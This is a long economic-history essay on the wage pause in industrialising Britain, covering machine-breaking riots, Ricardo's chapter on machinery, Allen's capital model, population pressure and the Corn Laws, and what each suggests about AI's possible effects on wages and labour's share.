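Weavers petitioned Parliament, and farm labourers rioted after threshing machines took their winter work. Before mechanisation, threshing (beating grain loose from its husks) provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one about ten times. Little new work made up for the loss, because the machines did not make the harvest any bigger and farmers ran them with horses, women and boys.

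The "Captain Swing" riots began in Kent in August 1830 and grew to more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the unrest. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) examines how much the machines mattered, using mentions of threshing machines in newspaper advertisements and farming surveys for 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with one or more.

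This comparison could mislead, for instance if farmers avoided buying machines where they feared trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil, which affected the spread of machines but should have had no effect of its own on unrest. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer Swing riots. Before 1830 these parishes had been about as peaceful as the others, which makes it more plausible that soil affected riots only through the machines.

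By this method, one extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with about 0.4 in the simpler regression. The larger number can't be literally true. Caprettini and Voth recorded about 600 machines, so 6.5 riots each would come to nearly 4,000, more than all the riots in their data. They explain that their sources missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had an advertisement mentioning one, so each recorded machine probably stands for several. The evidence that machines caused riots is good, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

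Having other work nearby weakened the link between machines and riots. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link was only a third as strong as in the more distant half, though this comparison uses the simpler regression and so is weaker evidence. Labourers near towns could leave for other jobs, an option many weavers lacked in 1820.

### Ricardo changes his mind

Ricardo entered Parliament in 1819 and told the House of Commons that year that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour". He reasoned that a machine leaves its owner's capital intact. If stocking makers could produce four times as many stockings but sell only twice as many, some would lose their jobs, but the capital that had employed them would employ as many people making something else. In March 1820 he still defended this view in a letter to the Scottish economist J. R. McCulloch. He added that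 if machines did push wages down, employers would find labour cheaper than the next machine and stop mechanising.

A year later Ricardo had reversed his position. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably persuaded him. He sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief, and in August 1819 the authorities had violently broken up a crowd of perhaps 60,000 in Manchester, in the Peterloo Massacre. Piero Sraffa, the editor of Ricardo's works, gives a different account in Liberty Fund's *Editor’s Intro to Principles of Political Economy* and does not mention the weavers. He follows the change through Ricardo's notes on a book by Malthus in the autumn of 1820, where Ricardo wondered what would happen to workers if horses did nearly all their work. Sraffa also quotes the diary of J. L. Mallet, who raised an objection at Ricardo's dinner table that year and wrote that Ricardo later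 told him it had led to the new chapter. Sraffa's account has better support, because Ricardo was still defending his old view seven months after Peterloo and Mallet heard the explanation from Ricardo himself. The unrest may have made Ricardo more willing to reconsider.

In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his main work, *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In it he says he had wrongly assumed that a country's gross income must rise whenever its net income does. By net income he meant profits and rents. Gross income also includes what supports the workers, so he thought the demand for labour depended on it.

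Ricardo imagines a capitalist with £20,000, who has £7,000 in buildings and tools and spends £13,000 on wages. In a normal year the workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000. The capitalist keeps £2,000 as profit, a return of 10 per cent, and has £13,000 to pay wages again. One year he sets half the men to building a machine.

| | Normal year | Year of building the machine | Each later year |
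|---|---|---|---|
| Spent on wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Value of machine built | – | £7,500 | – |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

At the end of the building year the capitalist has as much wealth as ever, but £7,500 of it is now a machine, which he can't use to pay wages. After taking his £2,000 profit he has £5,500 left for wages, so he can employ fewer than half as many people as before. From then on, output of £7,500 is enough to replace the £5,500 and pay him the same profit, so he loses nothing by employing fewer people. Ricardo concluded that workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was not mere prejudice.

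He claimed only that this could happen. Cheaper goods would let capitalists save more out of the same profit, and those savings would employ people again. He thought that in practice inventions came gradually and were mostly funded by new savings, without taking capital from existing jobs. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody in Britain.

McCulloch was appalled. *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (Ishii, 2018) recounts that he had just published an article arguing that displaced workers always find new work. If cotton became nine-tenths cheaper, he argued, people would buy far more of it, or would spend their savings on other goods and create jobs there. He told Ricardo that capitalists put up machines only if these produced more cheaply, and that he did not think total output could fall unless prices rose. In his own *Principles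 of Political Economy*, first published in 1825, after Ricardo's death, he argued that nobody would risk money on a machine just to earn the same profit as before, or a little more. Later economists, including Knut Wicksell, also objected that output would not fall in a competitive economy, although Paul Samuelson thought they had misread Ricardo.

McCulloch was right that cotton output rose, but the weavers were ruined anyway. Another case in Ricardo's chapter fits them better. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that he can produce more by feeding horses with the food that supported fifty of them. Even if total output rises, those fifty men lose their jobs unless it rises enough to employ them as well as the horses. Ricardo's 1820 point about falling wages is little comfort either, since the weavers kept their work by accepting less than half their former pay.

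McCulloch wrote again in June 1821. Near the end of the reply (*The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo, Vol. 8*), Ricardo considers the extreme case in which machines could do everything that labour did. Employers would then have no use for labour, he writes, and only people with enough capital to buy or hire a machine would have a claim to consume anything.

### Which jobs are like weaving in 1790?

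AI could increase demand for some workers, as the spinning mule did for weavers. For that to happen, AI must lower the cost of something they work with, customers must buy much more of the finished product, and the workers' own part of the job must still require people. Plausible candidates are people who test, approve or carry out what AI drafts. If AI can propose new drugs cheaply, laboratories may need more technicians to test them. If it can write software cheaply, companies may need more people to decide what to build and to check that it works. The gain depends on how much of the final cost AI removes. Cheaper architectural drawings would do little for builders, because drawings are a small part of the price of a house.

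How long the gain lasts depends partly on how easily others can enter the trade. Weaving was open to anyone, so newcomers probably pushed pay down before power looms were common. Requiring a licence or years of training would protect pay for longer, but it would also keep out people AI had displaced.

Workers stop gaining when AI can do their occupation's own task. Their pay had been high because they were the scarce step between a cheap input and a product in demand. Once a machine can do that step, they can charge no more than the machine costs, and cheap inputs no longer help them because the machine can use those too. For weavers, the interval between mechanized spinning and mechanized weaving was long because a spinning mule cannot weave, so inventors had to develop a separate machine and then spend decades improving it. The interval may be much shorter for office work, since an AI system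 that writes code can also learn to review it. It will probably be longer for laboratory and building work, because automating that also requires capable robots.

Displacement is also harder to escape if it comes late. Displaced spinners could turn to handloom weaving, but by the time the power loom arrived, the weavers had no similar trade to move into. *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, 2026), a summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's research, likewise says that automation is likely to lower wages unless it creates new tasks or more demand in complementary industries.

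Someone looking only at employment figures could miss what happened to handloom weavers. By 1820 their pay had fallen to less than half its 1806 level, yet the trade employed as many people in 1831 as in 1820.

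## Capital accumulation: how it could end a wage pause, and when it would not

Average pay in Britain rose slowly at first and then quickly, a pattern that the ruin of one trade, handloom weaving, doesn't explain. Allen explains both phases with one mechanism. New techniques made capital scarce, which raised profits, and capitalists invested part of those profits until capital was no longer scarce and pay could rise faster. If he is right, investment can end a wage pause without unions, votes or cheap food. But the mechanism works only while using capital requires workers, and AI might remove that requirement.

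### How scarce capital can hold wages down

Allen's model has three inputs: labour, capital and land. Technical progress in the model is labour-augmenting, meaning it raises the number of effective workers. If there are *L* workers, each *A* times as effective as at the start, the economy has *AL* effective workers. When *A* rises, each effective worker has less capital to work with unless investment keeps up.

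On the island, suppose a new technique makes every weaver 10 per cent more effective, but nobody builds more looms. Suppose also that looms and weavers are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.2. Output per worker then rises by 5 per cent, pay falls by 11 per cent and labour's share drops from 60 to 51 per cent. Looms are now the bottleneck, so an extra loom is worth much more than before and an extra weaver less. (A small improvement of this kind lowers pay whenever the elasticity is below capital's share of income, which here is 0.4.)

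British capital grew too slowly to end the wage pause. Allen's figures imply that between 1800 and 1830 capital per worker grew by about 0.4 per cent a year while workers' effectiveness grew by 1.3 per cent, so capital per effective worker fell by nearly a quarter over the period. In the model, this fall raises the return on capital and capital's share of income, and holds wages down.

The higher profits then pay for the investment that ends the shortage. Household budgets from the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so Allen assumes that all saving came from capitalists and landlords. He estimates that

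$$\frac{\text{investment}}{\text{output}} = 0.196 \times \text{profits' share} + 0.138 \times \text{rents' share}.$$

Investment can therefore rise as income shifts towards the people who save, even if nobody becomes thriftier. Actual investment rose from about 6 per cent of output in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s and 1840s. Putting Allen's income shares for 1840 (38.5 per cent for profits and 12.5 per cent for rents) into the formula gives 9.3 per cent, so the formula accounts for most of the rise but not all. Allen thinks canal building in the 1790s and railway building in the 1840s raised investment further. He also assumed that capitalists saved less in the 1760s and 1770s, which improved the fit.

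In Allen's account, capital was growing as fast as effective labour by the middle of the nineteenth century. Better techniques no longer made capital scarcer, so they raised pay along with output.

Allen concludes that wages could not have kept pace with productivity earlier, because property owners needed a larger share of income before they would save enough. This conclusion depends on workers saving nothing. If workers had received the extra income and saved a fifth of it, they could have paid for the same investment.

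### What more capital does to pay and to labour's share

A simpler model, without land and with a constant elasticity, shows how much depends on the elasticity. Call it *s*. When capital per effective worker rises by 1 per cent, the return on a unit of capital falls by 1/*s* per cent relative to the pay of an effective worker. There is 1 per cent more capital to earn that return, so the total income of capital relative to labour changes by 1 − 1/*s* per cent. Hence

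$$\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{labour income}} = c \times \left(\frac{K}{AL}\right)^{(s-1)/s}$$

where *K* is the capital stock and *c* is a constant.

If labour's share starts at 60 per cent, the ratio on the left is 40/60, or 0.667. When *s* is 0.2, the exponent is −4, so a 10 per cent rise in capital per effective worker lowers the ratio to 0.667 × 1.1⁻⁴ = 0.455 and raises labour's share to 1/1.455, or 68.7 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for other elasticities, along with the effects on output, pay and the return on capital when the number of workers and their effectiveness stay the same.

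| Elasticity | Output | Pay | Return on a unit of capital | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +3.4% | +18.5% | −26.4% | 68.7% |
| 1 | +3.9% | +3.9% | −5.6% | 60.0% |
| 2 | +3.9% | +2.0% | −2.8% | 58.9% |

In this model, more capital raises the wage even when the elasticity is above one, although labour's share of output falls. With an elasticity of 0.2, a modest amount of investment is enough to reverse a wage pause, because workers gain far more than the increase in output and the owners of capital lose. With an elasticity of 2, investment still raises wages, but most of the gain goes to the owners, and the gap between pay and output per worker keeps widening.

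### Where Allen's elasticity comes from

Allen derived the elasticity between capital and labour from a production formula called the translog, rather than measuring it directly. Unlike the Cobb-Douglas formula, the translog lets the shares of labour, capital and land change over time. To set its parameters, he used shares of 68 per cent for labour, 10 for capital and 22 for land in 1770, and 58, 32 and 10 in 1860. (Labour's shares in his own historical series are lower, 56.5 and 44.4 per cent, but they fall by a similar amount.) He then adjusted the rate of technical progress until the model's output matched historical output. The resulting elasticity is about 0.2 in 1810.

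He gives two reasons why it might have been so low. First, much investment went into housing and town services, which every new urban worker needed in roughly fixed amounts. Second, most industries had little choice of technique. In the 1760s, for example, Indian weavers were paid much less than English weavers but used similar looms.

Allen then compared the model with facts he had not used to calibrate it. It reproduced the date at which wages began to keep up with output, the doubling of the profit rate between 1800 and 1840 and its later stability, and the slow rise in land rents until the late nineteenth century. It also matched the broad movement of the shares up to 1913, although he had used no shares from after 1860. The errors were larger after 1860, which he attributes to trade, emigration and foreign investment, all of which the model omits.

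Allen also used the model to examine what caused the pause. When he held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, the model produced neither growth nor rising inequality. When he removed population growth, wages hardly lagged.

The main objection to Allen's model is that the fall in labour's share it explains may never have happened. In Crafts's estimates, the share rose from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860. If Crafts is right, Allen's low elasticity of substitution also lacks support, because he derived it from that fall. Under the constant-elasticity formula, if capital per effective worker fell by nearly a quarter while labour's share stayed about the same, the elasticity was close to one.

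Allen's successful comparisons of his model with the historical record don't fully answer this objection. His model matches consumption wages, which are the disputed measure, and he calculated the historical profits from those same wages. If that measure is wrong, a model built on it can still match much of the record, because both contain the same error.

Crafts's figures also make the investment boom harder to explain. He estimates that profits were only 28.3 per cent of income in 1840. If landlords saved as much as Allen says, capitalists would have had to save about a third of their profits to bring investment to 11 per cent of output, compared with about a quarter on Allen's figures. They might have done so, but then a higher saving rate would explain much of the rise in investment that Allen attributes to higher profits.

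Allen's account also does not fully fit the end of the pause. His figures imply that capital per worker grew by about 0.9 per cent a year between 1860 and 1900, while workers' effectiveness grew by 1.4 per cent a year for most of that time. By this simple measure, capital was still falling behind while wages were growing faster than output. Land complicates the comparison, but cheaper food and other causes probably contributed more to the rise in pay than Allen allows.

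Investment must still have helped British workers, since more capital raises pay at every elasticity in the table. The evidence that a shortage of capital caused the wage pause is much weaker.

### How much investment would AI require?

Even if AI makes people more effective without replacing them, as the inventions in Allen's model do, wages would catch up only if investment could keep pace.

Britain did not need much. Crafts's figures for 1840 put the capital stock at about 1.8 years of output. To stop capital per effective worker from falling, investment had to replace the 2.4 per cent of capital that wore out each year, equip a workforce growing by about 1.3 per cent, and match a rise in effectiveness of 1.4 per cent:

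$$1.8 \times (2.4 + 1.3 + 1.4) \approx 9 \text{ per cent of output.}$$

This is slightly less than Britain was investing by then. If effectiveness had grown by 5 per cent a year, the same calculation puts the required investment at nearly 16 per cent of national income. Capitalists who saved a fifth of their profits could have supplied that only if profits had been about 80 per cent of national income. Companies today can also borrow from pension funds and foreign investors, so the calculation is not a forecast. But it shows that if AI raised productivity several times as fast as steam and cotton machinery did, capital could stay scarce for a long time, and wages would lag for as long as it did.

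Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, find a similar shortage in a model of the current American economy that treats AI hardware as a separate kind of capital. When they double AI's weight in production, as if firms suddenly relied on it for more of their work, output falls by about 1.9 per cent because the economy has so little AI capital. Halving the price of AI raises output by about 1 per cent.

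### Modern estimates of the elasticity

Most modern estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below one, though higher than Allen's. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Havranek, Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. They think that figure is too high because journals favour some results over others and some studies use weak methods, such as comparisons between countries. After correcting for these problems, they estimate an average of 0.3.

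If AI capital resembled the capital in those studies, building more of it would raise pay faster than output, and labour's share would go up. That resemblance is doubtful, because the estimates lump together buildings, lorries, lathes and computers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that we can learn little from such a broad category about how easily AI in particular replaces workers. Economists often cite a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States, but *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) notes that those estimates concern traditional capital.

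The elasticity can also change. Allen thinks it rose during the nineteenth century because the power loom let producers choose between expensive machines and cheap labor, a choice nobody had in 1760. An invention that gives firms a new way to do without workers raises the elasticity, so estimates from before the invention are a poor guide to the elasticity afterward.

Direct estimates for AI are few and disagree. Luduvice and Pinheiro find an elasticity of substitution of about 0.89 between AI capital and a combination of highly skilled labour and equipment, which makes them complements, though only just. The estimate does not cover labour as a whole. The quality-adjusted stock of AI capital in their data grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, yet AI's weight in their estimated production formula is only about 2.4 per cent. Their data end before AI could do long pieces of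 work unaided.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution in a narrower case, between computing power and researchers inside AI companies. One specification assumes that companies need raw computing power, which has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. It gives an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that computing power and researchers replace each other easily. The other assumes that companies need to run experiments at the scale of their largest models, and these experiments have become more expensive. It gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean that the two hardly replace each other. Because the estimate depends so heavily on this assumption, these data can't settle how AI will affect labour's share.

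### A falling share does not require falling pay

In the simple model, more capital always raises the wage. It may not when AI is a separate kind of capital that competes with people for other inputs. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, Yango (2026) derives the threshold at which AI lowers labour's share and the threshold at which it lowers pay, and the two are far apart.

In Yango's model, workers and AI together do tasks using ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, which receives a fixed 33 per cent of income. If hours worked and ordinary capital stay the same, more AI capital lowers labour's share of income whenever the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour exceeds one. It lowers the wage only when that elasticity exceeds 1/0.33, or about 3.

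Between those values, workers get a smaller share of income but higher pay. In Yango's main example, where the elasticity is 2, a 10 per cent increase in AI capital raises output per worker by 1.38 per cent and lowers labour's share by 1.03 per cent, from 53 per cent of income to about 52.5. Pay rises by the difference, 0.35 per cent.

Above the second threshold, AI is so close a substitute for human labor that adding it is much like adding workers. More AI and the existing workers have to share the same buildings and machines, so each person's work is worth less. This fall in pay depends on ordinary capital staying fixed. If investors also expand ordinary capital until it earns the same return as before, the equations imply that more AI raises pay at any finite elasticity of substitution between AI and human labor.

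The effect on wages therefore depends on what investors build as well as how much. In Yango's full model, an improvement in AI at first draws savings away from ordinary capital. If companies spend on data centres at the expense of the equipment and premises that people work with, wages may rise little or even fall during the boom, and recover only once ordinary investment catches up. This was less of a problem in the Britain that Allen describes, because new houses, towns and most machines also required labour.

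Yango considers an elasticity above 3 implausible because the standard estimates he cites go no higher than about 1.3. But those estimates are also for ordinary capital, so they give no strong reason to rule out a much higher elasticity for AI systems that can do most of an office job.

### Could a lower labour share raise wages?

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that in today's rich countries a fall in labour's share would probably raise average pay. Average pay is labour's share multiplied by output per worker. Automation reduces labour's share but may raise output per worker by giving more of the work to capital. Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns, the labour share at which pay is highest depends only on the amount of capital per worker. If labour's share is above that level, reducing it raises pay.

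They estimate that it is above that level in all twelve countries they studied: the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and nine others in Europe. Using US data from 1954 to 2019, they find that a 1 per cent fall in labour's share of income (for example, from 60 to 59.4 per cent) would raise the average wage by 2.4 per cent. They attribute about 16 per cent of US real wage growth over the period to the actual fall in labour's share.

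The result holds only if firms compete and the labour share falls because of innovation or investment. Autor and Kausik accept that if the share falls because companies gain power over customers or workers, wages fall too. They also warn that average pay can rise while some workers lose, and that a lower labour share worsens inequality because relatively few people own most capital.

More seriously, their estimates depend on the unit in which they measure capital. With an elasticity of one, their equations imply that a lower share raises pay only if the share multiplied by the natural logarithm of capital per hour of work is greater than one. Suppose the share is 0.6 and there is $200 of capital for each hour worked. Then 0.6 × ln 200 is 3.2, and a lower share raises pay. If the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, 0.6 × ln 0.2 is −1.0, and a lower share cuts pay.

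This happens because the calculation holds total factor productivity fixed while changing the formula that turns capital and labour into output. How good the more automated technique is then depends on the units of measurement, when it should depend on evidence about the technique. The theorem still holds, but it can't show on its own whether a country's labour share is too high or too low for its workers. The claim about twelve countries is therefore weak evidence that automation by AI would raise wages.

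### When saving by the rich makes the gap permanent

In Allen's model the rich save, and their saving eventually helps workers. In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that saving by the rich tends instead to make inequality grow without limit, because they save more than other people and earn higher returns. The first outcome is possible if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below one, and the second if it is above one.

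In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They argue that until now capital has needed labour, much as hammers need hands, so when the rich accumulated more capital, its return fell and wages rose. Inequality from capital accumulation therefore corrected itself.

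They rely on direct estimates of the elasticity and on two observations about history. First, inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the bottleneck. If machines could already have replaced people easily, improving the far more numerous machines would have been more profitable. Second, the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries. If capital could have kept producing more capital without more workers, better technology should have permanently raised that rate.

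They expect AI and robots to end this. They define full automation as a state in which machines can make every good or service, or a close substitute, and capital is plentiful. Capital would then stay useful however much there was. Its share of income would approach 100 per cent, and people's incomes would depend almost entirely on what they owned.

Ownership is very unequal in the United States. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. On the Gini index, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, American incomes score 0.42 and American wealth 0.75. Trammell and Patel suggest that the score for incomes could reach 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate, and could rise further if the rich kept saving at a higher rate. They conclude that a steep, internationally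 coordinated tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent this.

Their forecast is about inequality and does not require workers to become poor. In a note added in January 2026, they say that under full automation people may still work and wages "may even be very high". They warn of a permanent fall in labour's share of income, which no amount of investment would reverse.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a rising capital share need not approach 100 per cent. An elasticity of substitution above one is enough for the share to rise as capital accumulates. The share approaches 100 per cent only if machines become perfect substitutes for people or capital grows without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if an extra machine always earns enough to cover its loss of value and persuade people to save, however many machines exist. Albrecht thinks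 rapid progress makes this harder because equipment becomes obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want a 3 per cent return, each extra machine must earn at least 33 per cent a year. Once extra machines earn less than that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 60 or 80 per cent.

Albrecht is right that an intermediate outcome is possible and that Trammell and Patel pass over it. His argument about obsolescence is less convincing. Old chips lose value largely because new ones are better and cheaper. This hurts people who already own chips, but it speeds up the growth of AI capital because the same saving buys more computing power. Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate that the quality-adjusted price of AI hardware fell by 97 per cent between 2013 and 2024.

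He also objects to the proposed tax. If people save only when they expect a certain after-tax return, a tax on capital makes them save less until the pre-tax return rises enough to offset the tax. Workers then have less capital to work with and earn less. Trammell and Patel agree that the tax would discourage saving and slow growth, but think it is still worthwhile. The harm to wages matters most while wages are still a large part of income, so the case for the tax is weaker during a transition to full automation than after it.

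Other critics doubt the premises. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi accepts that Piketty was wrong about the past, but thinks the forecast's assumptions are unlikely to all hold at once. One assumption is that the world stays stable and parents still pass wealth to their children after machines can replace all labour. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* replies that people will still want human connection and things made by other people.

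Trammell and Patel partly anticipate that last reply in their definition of full automation. It requires only that customers regard the machine-made version as a good enough alternative, not that machines take every job. The elasticity that determines labour's share therefore depends on what customers want as well as on what machines can do. If people insist on human nurses, teachers or musicians, they will spend more of their income on them as everything else gets cheaper, and labour's share could hold steady or even rise. If most people would accept a much cheaper machine, the few who would not could keep some workers well paid, but labour's share would still fall.

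## Population, land and the price of food

Capital was scarce in early industrial Britain partly because there were many more people to equip. England's population grew from about 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. Malthus and Ricardo thought that population growth would keep wages low even with plenty of machines, because land was limited. If they were right about these decades, new technology did not cause the wage pause, and wages might have fallen without it.

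### More people on the same land

When more people farm the same fields, they have to use poorer soil and work every acre harder, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Bouscasse and colleagues measured how strongly this pushed down English wages between 1250 and 1860. In the simplest version of their model only land and labour produce output, and

$$\text{wage} = \text{constant} \times \text{productivity} \times \left(\frac{\text{land}}{\text{workers}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

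so 1 per cent more workers lowers the wage by about α per cent. Given α, wages and population, productivity is whatever is left over. For wages they used Clark's series for unskilled building workers. For population they used an existing reconstruction from 1540 onwards, and village and manor records for earlier centuries.

They estimated α from the Black Death, which reached England in 1348. Changes in the labour market did not cause the plague, so the rise in pay that followed should show the effect of having fewer workers. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s and skipped the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their old level. Their estimate of α was 0.70, which means that losing 32 per cent of the population, their estimate for the plague, raises wages by about 31 per cent.

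By 1630, wages and population had both returned almost exactly to their 1300 levels, which suggests that productivity had hardly changed in between. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson estimate that productivity began to grow around 1600, by 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and by 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. In the version of their model that includes capital, growth of 2 per cent a decade allows population to rise by about 0.37 per cent a year without lowering wages. According to Crafts, population grew at almost that rate between 1700 and 1770, and then at 1.13 per cent a year until 1820.

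Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that population growth held wages down, and offer this as an alternative to the idea that capitalists took the gains. In Clark's series, wages stagnate from 1730 to 1800, earlier than in Allen's account. Bouscasse and colleagues note that the stagnation lasts a few decades longer in Feinstein's and Allen's wage figures.

Crafts uses a similar figure to judge how well workers did. He and Terence Mills had estimated that 1 per cent more people lowered wages by about 0.7 per cent, and that the pre-industrial economy could support population growth of slightly under 0.5 per cent a year at constant wages. By 1820 Britain had about 35 per cent more people than that rate would have produced. Multiplying 35 by 0.7 gives a fall in wages of about 25 per cent, the figure Crafts reports. With a constant elasticity, which is more accurate for a change this large, the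 fall is smaller:

$$1.35^{-0.7} \approx 0.81, \text{ or 19 per cent.}$$

On Allen's series, real consumption wages rose by 11.6 per cent between 1770 and 1820, which left them nearly 40 per cent higher than if the old relationship between population and pay had held. Crafts calls this "really quite a good outcome".

Coal explains part of the difference. In 1560, 88 per cent of the energy used in England and Wales came from draught animals, human muscle and firewood, all of which needed land for food, fodder or trees. By 1850, 92 per cent came from coal. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a 1 per cent increase in land would have raised output by 0.54 per cent before 1760 but by only 0.29 per cent in 1860. As land became less important, population growth pushed wages down less.

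The size of that change is uncertain. The model's formula implies that landowners received 54 per cent of national income before 1760 and workers 23 per cent, but Crafts's figures for 1770 are 22 and 61 per cent. Bouscasse and colleagues point out that land can earn less than its weight in the formula if land and labour are poor substitutes, but the discrepancy is large. The estimate of 0.7 is more secure, because it comes directly from wages and population and two separate methods give the same result.

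### Does population growth explain the gap between wages and output?

Population growth can slow wage growth without making wages fall behind output per worker. In the formula above, crowding the land lowers the average product of labour in the same proportion as the marginal product, so labour's share stays the same. Bouscasse and colleagues find a lag because they compare wages with total factor productivity, which crowding does not affect. Their explanation therefore fits well with Crafts's finding that output per worker and wages both grew slowly while labour's share held up, but it doesn't explain the fall in labour's share that Allen describes.

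In Allen's model, population growth makes wages lag behind output per worker, because new workers need houses and tools as well as land. When he simulates 1770 to 1860 without population growth, the lag almost disappears, and the shares of income going to labour, capital and land change very little.

This is because, from 1800 to 1830, more workers and better techniques each added about 1.3 per cent a year to effective labour, while capital grew by only 1.7 per cent a year. Without the extra workers, capital would have kept pace with effective labour even if investment had been somewhat slower. However, the simulation depends on Allen's assumption of a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which is disputed.

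Allen does not think population growth alone explains the pause. After 1860 the population grew as fast as it had in the first half of the century, yet wages rose quickly. He concludes that the pause required both population growth and faster technical progress, and that it ended when investment caught up with both. Bouscasse and colleagues put more weight on the declining importance of land. In both accounts, wages can rise while the population is still growing, so families don't need to have fewer children first.

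### Why surplus labour does not fit Britain

In 1954 the economist Arthur Lewis proposed a different link between labour supply and wages. In his model, a poor country has a large peasant sector that some people could leave without reducing output. They survive because families share what they produce. Factories can therefore hire as many people as they want at a wage close to subsistence. As industry grows, wages stay flat and all the gains go to profits, which pay for more factories. Once industry has absorbed the surplus workers, employers have to compete for labour, and wages start to rise with productivity.

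Lewis's model gives the same two phases as Allen's account of Britain, but Allen rejects it as an explanation. Farming employed only 36 per cent of British workers in 1801, compared with 75 to 80 per cent in the countries Lewis had in mind. Farm labourers earned a wage, which is hard to explain if their work added nothing. In Allen's view, Parliament's enclosure of common land did not drive workers off the land, and poor relief encouraged men to stay in the countryside. British wages were also far above subsistence by international standards. In the eighteenth century, wages in Britain and the Low Countries were the highest in Europe and Asia.

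These are good reasons to doubt that a national pool of idle farm workers set the wage. They don't rule out local surpluses, such as the women who had lost their income from hand spinning. Allen keeps the other half of Lewis's model, in which profits pay for the investment that eventually raises wages.

### War, harvests and the Corn Laws

Workers' living standards depended heavily on food prices. Around 1830, working-class families spent 65 per cent of their budgets on food, including 30 per cent on bread and flour.

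War was one reason food was expensive. Between 1792 and 1815, fighting and blockades cut Britain off from much of its usual grain supply from Prussia and Russia. Heblich, Redding and Zylberberg (2024), in *The Distributional Consequences of Trade*, find that the price of wheat relative to meat, dairy and other livestock products was on average 10.8 per cent higher in those years than before 1792. If wheat had risen that much relative to everything workers bought, their cost of living would have gone up by about 3 per cent. The increase was much larger than this average in years of bad harvests.

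When peace came, Parliament protected farmers from cheap imports. The Corn Law of 1815 banned foreign wheat whenever the British price was below 82.5 shillings a quarter (64 gallons). A sliding scale of duties replaced the ban in 1828. Protection varied from over 40 per cent in the mid-1830s, when imports almost stopped, to about 10 per cent between 1838 and 1842. Parliament repealed the laws in 1846, after bad harvests and a campaign by manufacturers.

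Irwin and Chepeliev (2020), in *The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel*, estimate that repeal of the Corn Laws raised real wages by only about 1 per cent. They built a model of the British economy from a table of what each industry bought and sold in 1841, then removed a 28 per cent tariff on grain. Imported grain became 20 per cent cheaper for British buyers, but the average price of all grain fell by only 4 to 5 per cent. Imports were a small part of consumption, British and foreign grain were imperfect substitutes, and higher British demand pushed up the foreign price.

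Other estimates are higher. Irwin and Chepeliev report that Jeffrey Williamson put the gain at 12 per cent for unskilled workers and 2 per cent for skilled ones. Williamson also thought the Corn Laws were equivalent to a much larger tariff, 54 per cent in the 1830s. Irwin and Chepeliev suspect that the structure of his model exaggerates the effects.

On a rough calculation, a gain of a few per cent is more likely than one of 12 per cent. If the whole 28 per cent tariff had come off the price of grain, grain would have been 22 per cent cheaper. With 30 per cent of spending on bread and flour, and ignoring the cost of milling and baking, the cost of living would have fallen by at most 7 per cent. Only part of the tariff came off the price, so the actual fall was probably smaller. A model of a single year can't show whether freer trade also made the economy grow faster, but wages in the years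 just after repeal did not depart noticeably from their earlier trend.

### Imported grain and emigration

The larger fall in grain prices came later, as railways and steamships opened up the American interior. Heblich and colleagues find that the price of wheat relative to livestock products fell by about 15 per cent between 1846 and 1871, and another 26 per cent by 1901. Between 1871 and 1901, the Americas' share of British wheat imports rose from 43 to 95 per cent.

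O'Rourke (1997), in *The European Grain Invasion, 1870–1913*, estimates that cheap grain raised real wages in Britain by 3 to 6 per cent, but finds that it lowered them elsewhere in Europe. A likely reason is that more people in other countries worked in farming, so the loss of farm work outweighed the benefit of cheaper bread.

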